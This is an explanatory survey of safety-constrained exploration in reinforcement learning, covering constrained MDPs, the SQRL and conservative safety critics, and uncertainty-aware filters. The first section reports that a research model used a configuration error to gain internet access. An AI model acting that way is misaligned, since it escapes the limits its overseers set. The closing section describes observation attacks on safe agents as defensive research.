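# Safety-constrained exploration in reinforcement learning: safety critics, constrained policy optimisation and preference-aligned action priors

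## Exploration, safety constraints and feasible behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward. The agent is not shown the right answer, so it tries actions, observes the results, and shifts towards those that earned more. Trying an action to find out what it does is called exploration, while repeating the action that looks best so far is called exploitation. Every agent has to divide its time between the two. Safety-constrained exploration means letting an agent explore while trying to keep the damage from its trials within a limit.

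Researchers try to make exploration safer in three main ways. Some train a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and block actions with high estimates. Others restrict updates to the agent's behaviour so that its expected cost stays under a limit as it learns. A third group starts the agent with a distribution over actions, learned from earlier data or human preferences, that favours sensible behaviour. All three approaches need a definition of "safe", and the available definitions conflict even in very simple cases.

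*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that must move a box from one place to another, preferably without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. The example illustrates side effects, since a reward that depends only on the box gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase. Adding a penalty for broken vases gives it a reason, but a robot that starts out knowing nothing must still discover which movements trigger the penalty, and the direct way to do that is to break a vase. This kind of trial and error is unacceptable when the robot could fall down stairs or injure a toddler. The concern also extends to systems without physical bodies. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according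 to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (for the robot, its position and speed, and the positions of the box and the vase) and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. If the robot's camera misses the vase, the agent has no information about the vase, and no rule based on the information it does have can protect it.

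A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending, and a rollout is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that a policy produces along the way.

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, where the return of a rollout is its discounted sum of rewards:

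$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine-tenths as much. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks with no fixed end, and it favours earlier rewards.

An agent is on one side of a pit, and its goal is on the other. It chooses once among three options. It can wait where it is until the episode ends, with no reward and no risk of falling into the pit. It can take the bridge, which is one step long and leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the pit with probability 0.1. Or it can take the detour, which is two steps long and leads to the goal with probability 0.98 and into the pit with probability 0.02. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, which is 1. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first, so the expected return is 0.9 ×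 1 = 0.9 for the bridge and 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 for the detour.

| Choice | Steps | Probability of goal | Probability of pit | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | until the episode ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.882 |

An agent that maximises only return takes the bridge, because its return is 0.018 higher than the detour's. On the bridge, the agent falls into the pit one time in ten, five times as often as on the detour.

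Most learning algorithms use two functions to summarise such prospects. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. In the crossing, the last column of the table lists the action values at the start. For a policy that picks among the three choices uniformly at random, the value of the start is the average of these action values, 0.594.

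The Bellman equation ties the action value now to the action values one step later:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s', a')$$

An action's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose all of the detour's risk lies on its second step. The first step then earns nothing and leads to a halfway point worth 0.98, so the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, as before. The equation lets the agent learn from each step without waiting for the episode to finish. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate of $Q(s, a)$ part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the next state.

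If the agent knew $P$ and $r$, it could solve the Bellman equation without ever crossing the bridge. In reinforcement learning it normally knows neither. It can estimate the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 only by crossing repeatedly, and each crossing yields a single outcome, goal or pit. If it tries the detour first, reaches the goal, and then always repeats its best action so far, it will never learn about the bridge. The usual remedy is to add randomness. In the simplest version, called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability epsilon and the best-looking action otherwise.

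Random exploration of this kind is as likely to choose an action that sends the robot down the stairs as any other. An agent also can't reliably estimate the risk of rare failures from a few trials. If each crossing of the bridge carries a 10% risk of a fall, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of crossing five times without falling, and would then estimate the risk as zero from its own data.

### Three ways to write the constraint

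A limit on falls is easier to state and check than a reward penalty for each fall. To set a penalty, the designer must decide in advance how much a fall counts relative to a success. If the penalty is too low, the agent stays on the bridge, and if it is too high, the agent never leaves the start. An engineer may not know how many successful deliveries are worth one broken robot, but still be quite sure that the project can tolerate at most one fall in twenty runs.

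The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, builds that limit into the problem. It adds a cost $c(s, a)$, separate from the reward, which is often 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The cost can have its own discount $\gamma_c$, and with $\gamma_c = 1$ late failures count in full. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own budget. The formula does not supply the cost signal, so somebody has to decide what counts as damage and measure it. Leike and colleagues warn that spelling out every such condition is laborious and brittle. They tested two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, in small grid environments where the reward left out part of what the designers wanted. With some tuning, both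 agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score that included safety, as expected, since neither had any mechanism for handling what the reward left out.

In the crossing example, suppose a fall has a cost of 1, costs are undiscounted and the budget is 0.05. The bridge, with a risk of 0.1, exceeds the budget, while the detour, with a risk of 0.02, stays within it. The optimal policy for this CMDP randomises between them, taking the bridge with probability 3/8 and the detour with probability 5/8. Its risk is 0.0375 + 0.0125 = 0.05, which exactly meets the budget, and its expected return is 0.88875, slightly better than that of the detour alone. The constraint allows this policy because it applies to the average risk, even though the agent takes the bridge, at twice the permitted risk, in three runs out of eight.

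The safety constraint also averages risk across starting states, so a robot that falls with probability 0.09 on wet floors and 0.01 on dry ones meets a budget of 0.05 if half the floors are wet. Whether that is acceptable presumably depends on who faces the higher risk.

A constraint on the probability of failure is a different condition:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{failure at some step } t) \le \delta$$

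Where a failure ends the episode and the cost carries no discount, as in the crossing, the expected cost and the probability of failure are equal. They can differ when a rollout can contain several failures. A robot that bumps the furniture once in every run averages one bump per run, and so does a robot that has 99 clean runs and then hits the furniture a hundred times in the next. But the probability of at least one bump in a run is 1 for the first robot and 0.01 for the second. A limit on the probability therefore favours the second robot, while a limit on the expected total treats the two alike. The expected total is probably the right quantity to limit when each failure does minor damage, such as scuffing a table leg, and the probability when a single failure is a disaster.

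The probability of at least one failure is never greater than the expected number of failures, so keeping the expected number under 0.05 also keeps the probability under 0.05. The reverse is false, because a single run can contain several failures. The bound can also fail when the cost is discounted. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a fatal fall at each step of a 100-step task. It falls in about 63% of its runs, but with a cost discount of 0.9 its expected discounted cost is only about 0.09, because falls late in the task add very little. A designer who set a budget of 0.1 on the discounted cost, thinking of it as a 10% risk, would approve this robot despite its 63% risk of falling.

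The strictest option is a state constraint, a condition that has to hold at every step of every rollout:

$$g(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

Here $g$ might be the robot's speed minus a speed limit, or the estimated risk of future failure minus a threshold. The constraint is not averaged over runs or starting states. In the crossing, applying a threshold of 0.05 to each choice rules out the bridge and the 3/8 mixture that depends on it, leaving the detour as the best choice. A threshold of zero also rules out the detour, because it has some risk of the pit, so the agent has to wait.

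So for the same budget, the solution to this small problem is the mixture if the limit applies to the policy on average, and the detour if it applies to each choice.

### Safe now and safe later

It is not enough for an agent to meet a condition now if it will soon be forced to break it. For example, a robot rolling towards a staircase at 1 metre per second, 20 centimetres from the edge, still meets the condition "stay off the stairs". But if its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second, it needs 50 centimetres to stop, so it can no longer avoid falling.

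This robot lacks feasibility. A state is feasible if it satisfies the constraint and the agent has at least one action there that leads only to other feasible states. Although this definition refers to itself, an iterative procedure can find the feasible states. It starts with all the states that satisfy the constraint and removes those from which every available action might lead outside the set. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the ones just removed, so the procedure repeats with the smaller set until there is nothing more to remove. For the robot, it removes a band of positions in front of the stairs that is wider at higher speeds. The procedure requires the transition probabilities, which an exploring agent doesn't know, so learning methods estimate feasibility instead.

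A robot permanently parked a metre from the stairs is feasible, and so is the agent that waits beside the pit. Waiting satisfies the limit on expected cost, the limit on the probability of failure and the state constraint, at any threshold down to zero. In a CMDP, waiting is worse than the detour only in the objective, where it earns 0 and the detour earns 0.882. The constraint alone does not distinguish the detour from a stalled rollout, meaning one that stays feasible but gets no closer to completing the task.

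Leike and colleagues faced the same question when deciding how to score their environments. An agent that does nothing is safe in all of them, but they allowed it to score lower than an agent that reaches its objective unsafely, which they admit seems counter-intuitive. In their grid with a pushable box, an agent loses 1 point per step, earns 50 for reaching the goal, and loses a further 10 for pushing the box into a corner, where it can never be moved back. An agent that stands still for the full 100 steps scores −100, far below one that pushes the box into a corner and reaches the goal. The hidden score was meant to represent everything the designers wanted, including completing the task.

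### Safety at the end and safety on the way

The CMDP formula constrains a single policy, but learning produces a long series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, each a revision of the one before. A method can therefore violate the constraints many times during training and still deliver a final policy that satisfies them. Leike and colleagues rule this out by defining safe exploration to require that the agent respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. If an agent trains in an accurate simulator and reaches the physical world only afterwards, the final policy may be all that matters, because a simulated fall does no physical damage. For a robot that learns on real floors, training is part of deployment, so the safety of the intermediate policies matters too.

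Suppose the agent at the pit chooses at random for its first 1,000 episodes and then settles on the detour. The final policy has a risk of 0.02, well within the budget. But during those first 1,000 episodes, the agent would fall about 40 times on average, about 33 times from the bridge and 7 from the detour.

The awkward part is that this training was within budget too. A random choice among waiting, the bridge and the detour has an average risk of 0.04, so every one of those 1,000 episodes satisfied the limit of 0.05 on expected cost. A budget per rollout grows with the number of rollouts, and at 0.05 it permits 50 falls in 1,000 episodes. If the real limit is the number of robots the laboratory can afford to replace, it has to apply to the total over the whole of training:

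$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[\text{failures in episode } k] \le D$$

"Safe training" can mean that the final policy is within budget, that every policy during training is within budget, or that the running total stays below a cap. The 1,000 random episodes meet the first two definitions but fail the third for any cap below 40.

No learning rule can guarantee zero failures when failures are the only source of information about danger. Two worlds might be identical except that a bridge is sound in one and collapses in the other. Until the agent steps on the bridge, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. A rule that leads it to try the sound bridge will therefore also lead it to try the one that collapses. The only rule that never leads to a fall is one that never tries the bridge in either world, so the agent gives up the crossing even where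 it is harmless. This also assumes the agent knows that waiting is safe. If it has to learn that from experience too, it has no first move that is guaranteed to be safe.

A learned risk estimate has the same problem. A network trained to predict failure from data that contains no failures can fit that data perfectly by predicting zero risk everywhere.

One failure is also not enough to determine whether a path is acceptable. To be 95% confident that a path has a risk below 0.05, an agent with no other information needs 59 crossings in a row without a fall. The detour does have a risk below 0.05, but an agent that crosses it 59 times still has about a 70% chance of falling at least once, so it will usually fall before it can establish that the detour is acceptable.

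The argument assumes that the agent's own failures are its only source of information about danger, but practical methods use others. Engineers can give the agent records of earlier failures from a simulator or another robot, though in the latter case a real robot has still failed. They can measure something that gives warning before the damage is done, such as the distance to the edge or the tilt of the robot's body. A person can stand by with a stop button. Designers can also assume that similar states behave similarly, so that a wobble on the first plank is evidence about the second. With any of these, an agent may well get through training without failing itself, but the guarantee depends on how reliable the records, sensor, person or assumption are.

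## How a safety critic is trained

A safety critic needs examples of failure, and methods differ in where those failures happen. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which collects them in an earlier training phase where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator, on a slow-moving robot or with a person standing by. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent fail in the task itself, and trains the critic to overestimate risk to try to keep failures few.

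### The Bellman equation for failure

The only safety information SQRL needs is a failure indicator $I(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. An engineer can easily tell that a robot has fallen or that a hand has dropped a cube. Listing every posture from which the robot is about to fall is much harder, so the critic must learn to recognise these postures from the falls.

Let $Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent will fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. If $s$ is already a failure, this probability is 1. If not, any failure has to happen from the next state onwards, so the probability is the average of $Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}$ over the possible next states and next actions. Putting the two cases together, and adding a discount, gives the equation SQRL uses:

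$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[\gamma_{\text{safe}}\, Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

The factor $1 - I(s)$ treats the first failure as the end of the episode. Each episode then contributes at most one failure, so the result is a probability when $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 1$. Without this factor, a robot that had fallen over would add 1 to the total at every step it lay on the floor, and the total would measure how long it stayed there.

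The agent can learn this function one step at a time, just as it learns action values for reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a version that keeps a table of the probabilities of staying safe. Each update takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the new target, and since both lie between 0 and 1, so does the result. SQRL instead uses a neural network and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A network's output can fall outside this range unless constrained, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap theirs at 1.

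The safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is separate from the reward discount and much lower. SQRL's default is 0.7, with 0.65 for its navigation task, whereas reward discounts are typically around 0.99. A low value stops the failure signal from spreading too far back in time, but the critic then no longer estimates the undiscounted probability of failure. With the default discount, a failure certain to happen $n$ steps ahead gets an estimate of $0.7^n$. SQRL's default threshold for rejecting an action is 0.1, so it rejects an action that leads to certain failure in six steps (0.118) and accepts one that leads to certain failure in seven (0.082).

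Whether six steps is enough depends on how quickly the agent can recover from danger. The robot rolling towards the stairs at 1 metre per second needs a full second to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, the action that makes the fall unavoidable can come ten steps before the fall. The critic's estimate for that action is then about 0.03, so the action passes.

### Whose future behaviour the critic evaluates

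The estimate can depend heavily on the policy $\pi$ in the equation. Suppose the halfway point of the detour in the crossing example offers two actions, a careful step with a risk of 0.02 and a jump with a risk of 0.5. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability, the first step of the detour has a failure probability of 0.26 (without discounting). If the agent never jumps, the probability is 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 therefore rules out the first step under the random policy but allows it under the careful one, although the step itself is harmless.

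Many learning algorithms store all past experience and train on samples from it. Early in training the policy is close to random, so the stored data contains many cases where the agent took a sensible action and then a reckless one. A critic trained on all of this data would mark the sensible action as dangerous. But training the critic also requires reckless data, because that is where the failures are.

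Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic to evaluate the policy it constrains. The agent collects rollouts while the current critic blocks actions it rates as too risky, and those rollouts are used to update the critic. In this data, the behaviour that follows a safe action is mostly safe too, so the critic learns to give that action a low failure probability. They also train the critic on a small store of recent rollouts, which they found gave better estimates of this probability.

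In their code, however, Srinivasan and colleagues draw the next action $a'$ from the unconstrained policy when computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. They explain that the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training and would reject most safe actions. The critic in their experiments therefore estimates the risk of a policy that is probably somewhat less safe than the one the agent follows.

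### Pre-training, masking and the guarantee

In the first phase, pre-training, the agent practises an easier task and is allowed to fail. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards the agent for varying its actions, so it encounters a wide range of dangerous situations. The agent also favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because data near the border between safe and unsafe is the most useful for training the critic. The designers also tune the threshold and the safety discount in this phase, since tuning them on the real task would cause real failures.

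The agent then moves to the target task, where failures matter, and takes the critic with it. Masking restricts the policy to actions whose estimated risk is within the threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. The table applies the rule to the crossing, with a threshold of 0.05, an accurate critic and a policy that initially chooses uniformly at random.

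| Choice | Failure probability | Estimate with safety discount 0.7 | Result | Probability before masking | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | passes | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 0.07 | rejected | 1/3 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.0098 | passes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Masking cuts the average risk from 0.04 to 0.01, but it also cuts the expected return from 0.594 to 0.441, because half of the probability of taking the bridge shifts to waiting. The critic has no information about reward, so the agent still has to learn from the reward that the detour is better than waiting.

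With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the agent can't check every option. It samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The training objective also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so that the mask rejects fewer of them over time.

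Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy the agent uses on the target task keeps its discounted failure probability within $\epsilon$. They say that they make the assumptions for the analysis and not in the experiments, and the assumptions are demanding:

1. The critic is exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Any step that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. The detour breaks this assumption, because its final step has a risk of 0.02 and the threshold is 0.05.
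3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that come up in the target task.
4. Every safe state has some action with a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

The fourth condition looks too weak. A state in which the best available action fails 99 times in 100 satisfies it, but every action there has a failure probability far above the threshold, so the mask blocks them all. The proof requires at least one action with a failure probability below the threshold, which is much closer to feasibility as defined earlier. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet in practice, since the point of moving to a new task is to do something new.

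### What SQRL achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. The first is a two-dimensional navigation task much like the crossing, with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, a longer route around them and random noise in the agent's movements. In the second, a four-legged robot learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to speed up to 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then has to rotate it 50% further without dropping it.

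In the navigation task, the SQRL agent fell in about 1% of cases while learning the target task. All the methods eventually learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often when the same learner had no safety critic. SQRL also learned faster on this robot, apparently because a fall ends the episode, so a learner that falls often keeps losing its progress.

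The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but unconstrained SAC achieved higher reward. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious safety policy. That is plausible, because the critic learned which actions are unsafe from quarter turns, and the new task needs larger turns.

In the navigation task, the agent went the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and straight between the pits at 0.2. The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent takes.

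The 1% and 5% figures exclude failures during pre-training. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them had the same pre-training. But an estimate of how many robots the whole project will break must also include the pre-training failures, unless pre-training took place in a simulator.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

In Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), the agent starts on the real task with an untrained critic, without a separate practice phase, and gets only a binary signal when it fails. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are then unavoidable. They worry that an ordinary critic will misjudge the risk of failure for actions it has little data on, and that underestimating this risk does more damage than overestimating it.

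They train the critic $Q_C$ by minimising a sum of two parts:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\,[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the store of past experience, and the second term is the usual Bellman error. The first term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. This first term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, which uses the opposite sign so that the critic underestimates reward.

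The size of the effect is easy to work out if a table replaces the network. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The estimated risk rises by $\alpha$ for an action that the current policy chooses twice as often as it appears in the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, which is large for a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1. The estimate falls by $\alpha/2$ for an action that the policy chooses half as often as it appears in the data. The critic overestimates risk on average over the policy's own choices, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

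When the agent acts, it samples an action from its policy and checks the estimate against a threshold. If the estimate is too high it samples again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate. The threshold changes from one round of training to the next:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat{V}_C)$$

where $d$ is the budget for the probability of failure and $\hat{V}_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. More failures in one round mean a stricter threshold in the next. With a budget of 0.05, two failures in the last 100 episodes and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. If the agent used up its whole budget in the last round, the threshold is zero.

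The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the budget over roughly 100 steps, the effective length of a task at that discount. It would be far too strict in the two-step crossing, where the agent would reject the detour because its risk is 0.02, and wait instead.

### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the failure probability of each new policy. Their argument uses the advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the risk of an action minus the average risk of the policy in that state. This can't be larger than the risk itself, so any action that passes the threshold also has an estimated advantage below it. Rearranging the formula for the threshold then shows that the old policy's measured failure rate plus the scaled advantage is at most $d$. Three corrections turn this into a statement about the true failure probability of the new policy, $V_C^{\text{new}}$:

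$$V_C^{\text{new}} \;\le\; d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old failure rate from a limited number of episodes. It shrinks as the number of samples grows, and because it is a statistical error, the whole bound holds with high probability and not with certainty.
- $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage. It enters with a minus sign, so deliberate overestimation lowers the limit.
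- The last term covers the change from the old policy to the new one. $\delta$ limits how far one update may move the policy, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. At the settings used in the experiments this term can be far larger than 1, in which case the bound says little.

The bound also assumes that the agent only takes actions that pass the check. If 100 sampled actions all fail the check, the agent takes a failing action anyway. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Even with a budget of zero, they saw quite a few failures, though the failure rate dropped below the specified limits after about 500 episodes.

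A second proof covers the total number of failures over training. If the failure budget per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the training round, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the amount of experience. Four times as much training roughly doubles the limit on failures. This suits a laboratory with a limited supply of robots better than a fixed budget per episode does, although the total can still grow without limit as training continues.

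Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated domains. In two of them, a point-shaped agent and a car have to cross an area with traps. In another two, a robot arm has to push a block, in one without toppling it and in the other without leaving a marked region. In the fifth, a four-legged robot has to walk without falling. They compared CSC with an unconstrained learner, one with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a critic that uses an ensemble of networks. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the ensemble also eventually got close to zero failures, but CSC got there much sooner, which is what matters if the agent is learning on a real robot. Stricter budgets led to fewer failures but slower learning.

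Each result averages only four training runs, and the walking robot started from a controller that could already stand. In the car task, adding 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures further. That seems like little extra work when a failure could do serious damage.

### When the estimates are too high

A critic that overestimates risk can block too many actions and also fail to guide the policy. Policy updates follow the slope of the risk estimate, which is how the estimate changes with the action. If the critic gives every nearby action an estimate of about 0.9, the slope is nearly zero and doesn't show which direction is safer. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with the true costs in a car navigation task. The error in the slope was 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

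The alternative measures how strongly each recorded step influences the critic's parameters, treats a strong influence as a sign of uncertainty, and adds more caution where uncertainty and predicted cost are both high. The error in the slope fell to 0.10. The table gives average cost per episode, with reward in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
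|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

The new critic achieves lower cost and higher reward than the conservative one in three of the six tasks, but it still exceeds the cost limit in four of the six. The headline reduction in violations of about 40% is relative to an agent with no safety critic. Surprisingly, the conservative critic has a higher average cost than the plain one in four tasks, so deliberate overestimation often did not improve safety in this comparison. However, the results vary a lot between runs, and the differences in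 CarGoal1 are too small to support a conclusion.

Early failures can also make an agent too cautious without any deliberate bias. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward-learning agent to cross an island grid, with a penalty for stepping into the water. After a few early penalties, the agent rated every state as bad and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. An otherwise identical agent that also received its distance from the nearest water learned to reach the goal.

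Mani and colleagues argue that a single risk number, as in SQRL and CSC, leaves out too much information. They train a network to predict the probability of each possible number of steps until the next failure, and give that prediction to the policy as an extra input. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the extra input reduced CPO's drops from 6,667 to 4,797. In a simulated driving task, it raised CPO's success rate from about 9% to 47%.

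The rule for rejecting actions can also be flawed. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) examines a transferred critic that rejects any action scoring below the average for its state. Unless all the scores are equal, some action is always below average, so the rule rejects actions even when all of them are safe. In grid worlds where only the goal gives a reward, the agent could get stuck in a safe region. Doan and colleagues applied the rule only in states that resembled earlier dangerous ones, and their agent explored better in three lava-crossing grids.

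### Unfamiliar states

Underestimating the probability of failure is more dangerous than overestimating it, and underestimates tend to occur where data are scarce. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that its method for learning failure probabilities may not distinguish a safe region from one with very little data. The method may also overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions, on images of a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle. For actions that would drive the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the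 rectangle is safe.

Seo and colleagues train several predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The predictors tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the critic treats strong disagreement itself as a failure. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Safety filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time |
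|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Plain learned filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Filter with a conservative loss | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Filter that avoids disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% |

The conservative loss, adapted from the method that CSC builds on, did slightly worse here than the plain filter. This suggests that raising all the estimates is less effective than identifying where the critic lacks data. Avoiding disagreement slowed the arm somewhat, and a cruder uncertainty measure that also counted ordinary randomness slowed it far more. The cruder measure cut failures to 18%, but the arm ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

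Seo and colleagues also tried the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with their filter than with the plain one. They don't claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they note that the predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, where the predictors may make the same mistake.

Two methods deal with a model that becomes inaccurate after deployment. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the actual outcome and makes the safety filter more cautious as the errors grow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) examines critics that judge an action by first predicting the next state with a fixed model of the robot. When the real dynamics changed a lot, such a critic either intervened needlessly or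 missed imminent failures. A critic that takes the state and action directly as input, as in SQRL and CSC, performed better.

### Perturbed observations

Even an accurate critic gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong state. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied small changes to what a safe agent observes, while the true state and the environment stay the same. Such changes could come from a faulty sensor or an attacker. The paper proposes two attacks, one that searches for the change that leads the policy to the actions with the highest predicted cost, and one that searches for the change that leads it to the highest predicted reward.

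Raising an agent's reward can be an attack, because if the agent already has the best return that the constraint allows, any higher return must break the constraint. In the crossing, the best policy within a budget of 0.05 mixes the bridge and the detour for a return of 0.88875. An attacker who gets the agent to take the bridge every time raises the return to 0.9 but doubles the risk to 0.1, and anyone monitoring only the reward would see a slight improvement.

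Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much expected cost an attack on a single step can add:

$$2L\eta\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $\eta$ is the largest change the attacker can make, $C_m$ is the highest possible cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. A policy that reacts smoothly to its observations is therefore harder to attack. Liu and colleagues also conclude from $p_s$ that an agent should keep its distance from danger. That is sensible advice, but the formula hardly supports it, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the second term in the brackets is 99 times $C_m$, while the first term, which contains $p_s$, is at most $C_m$.

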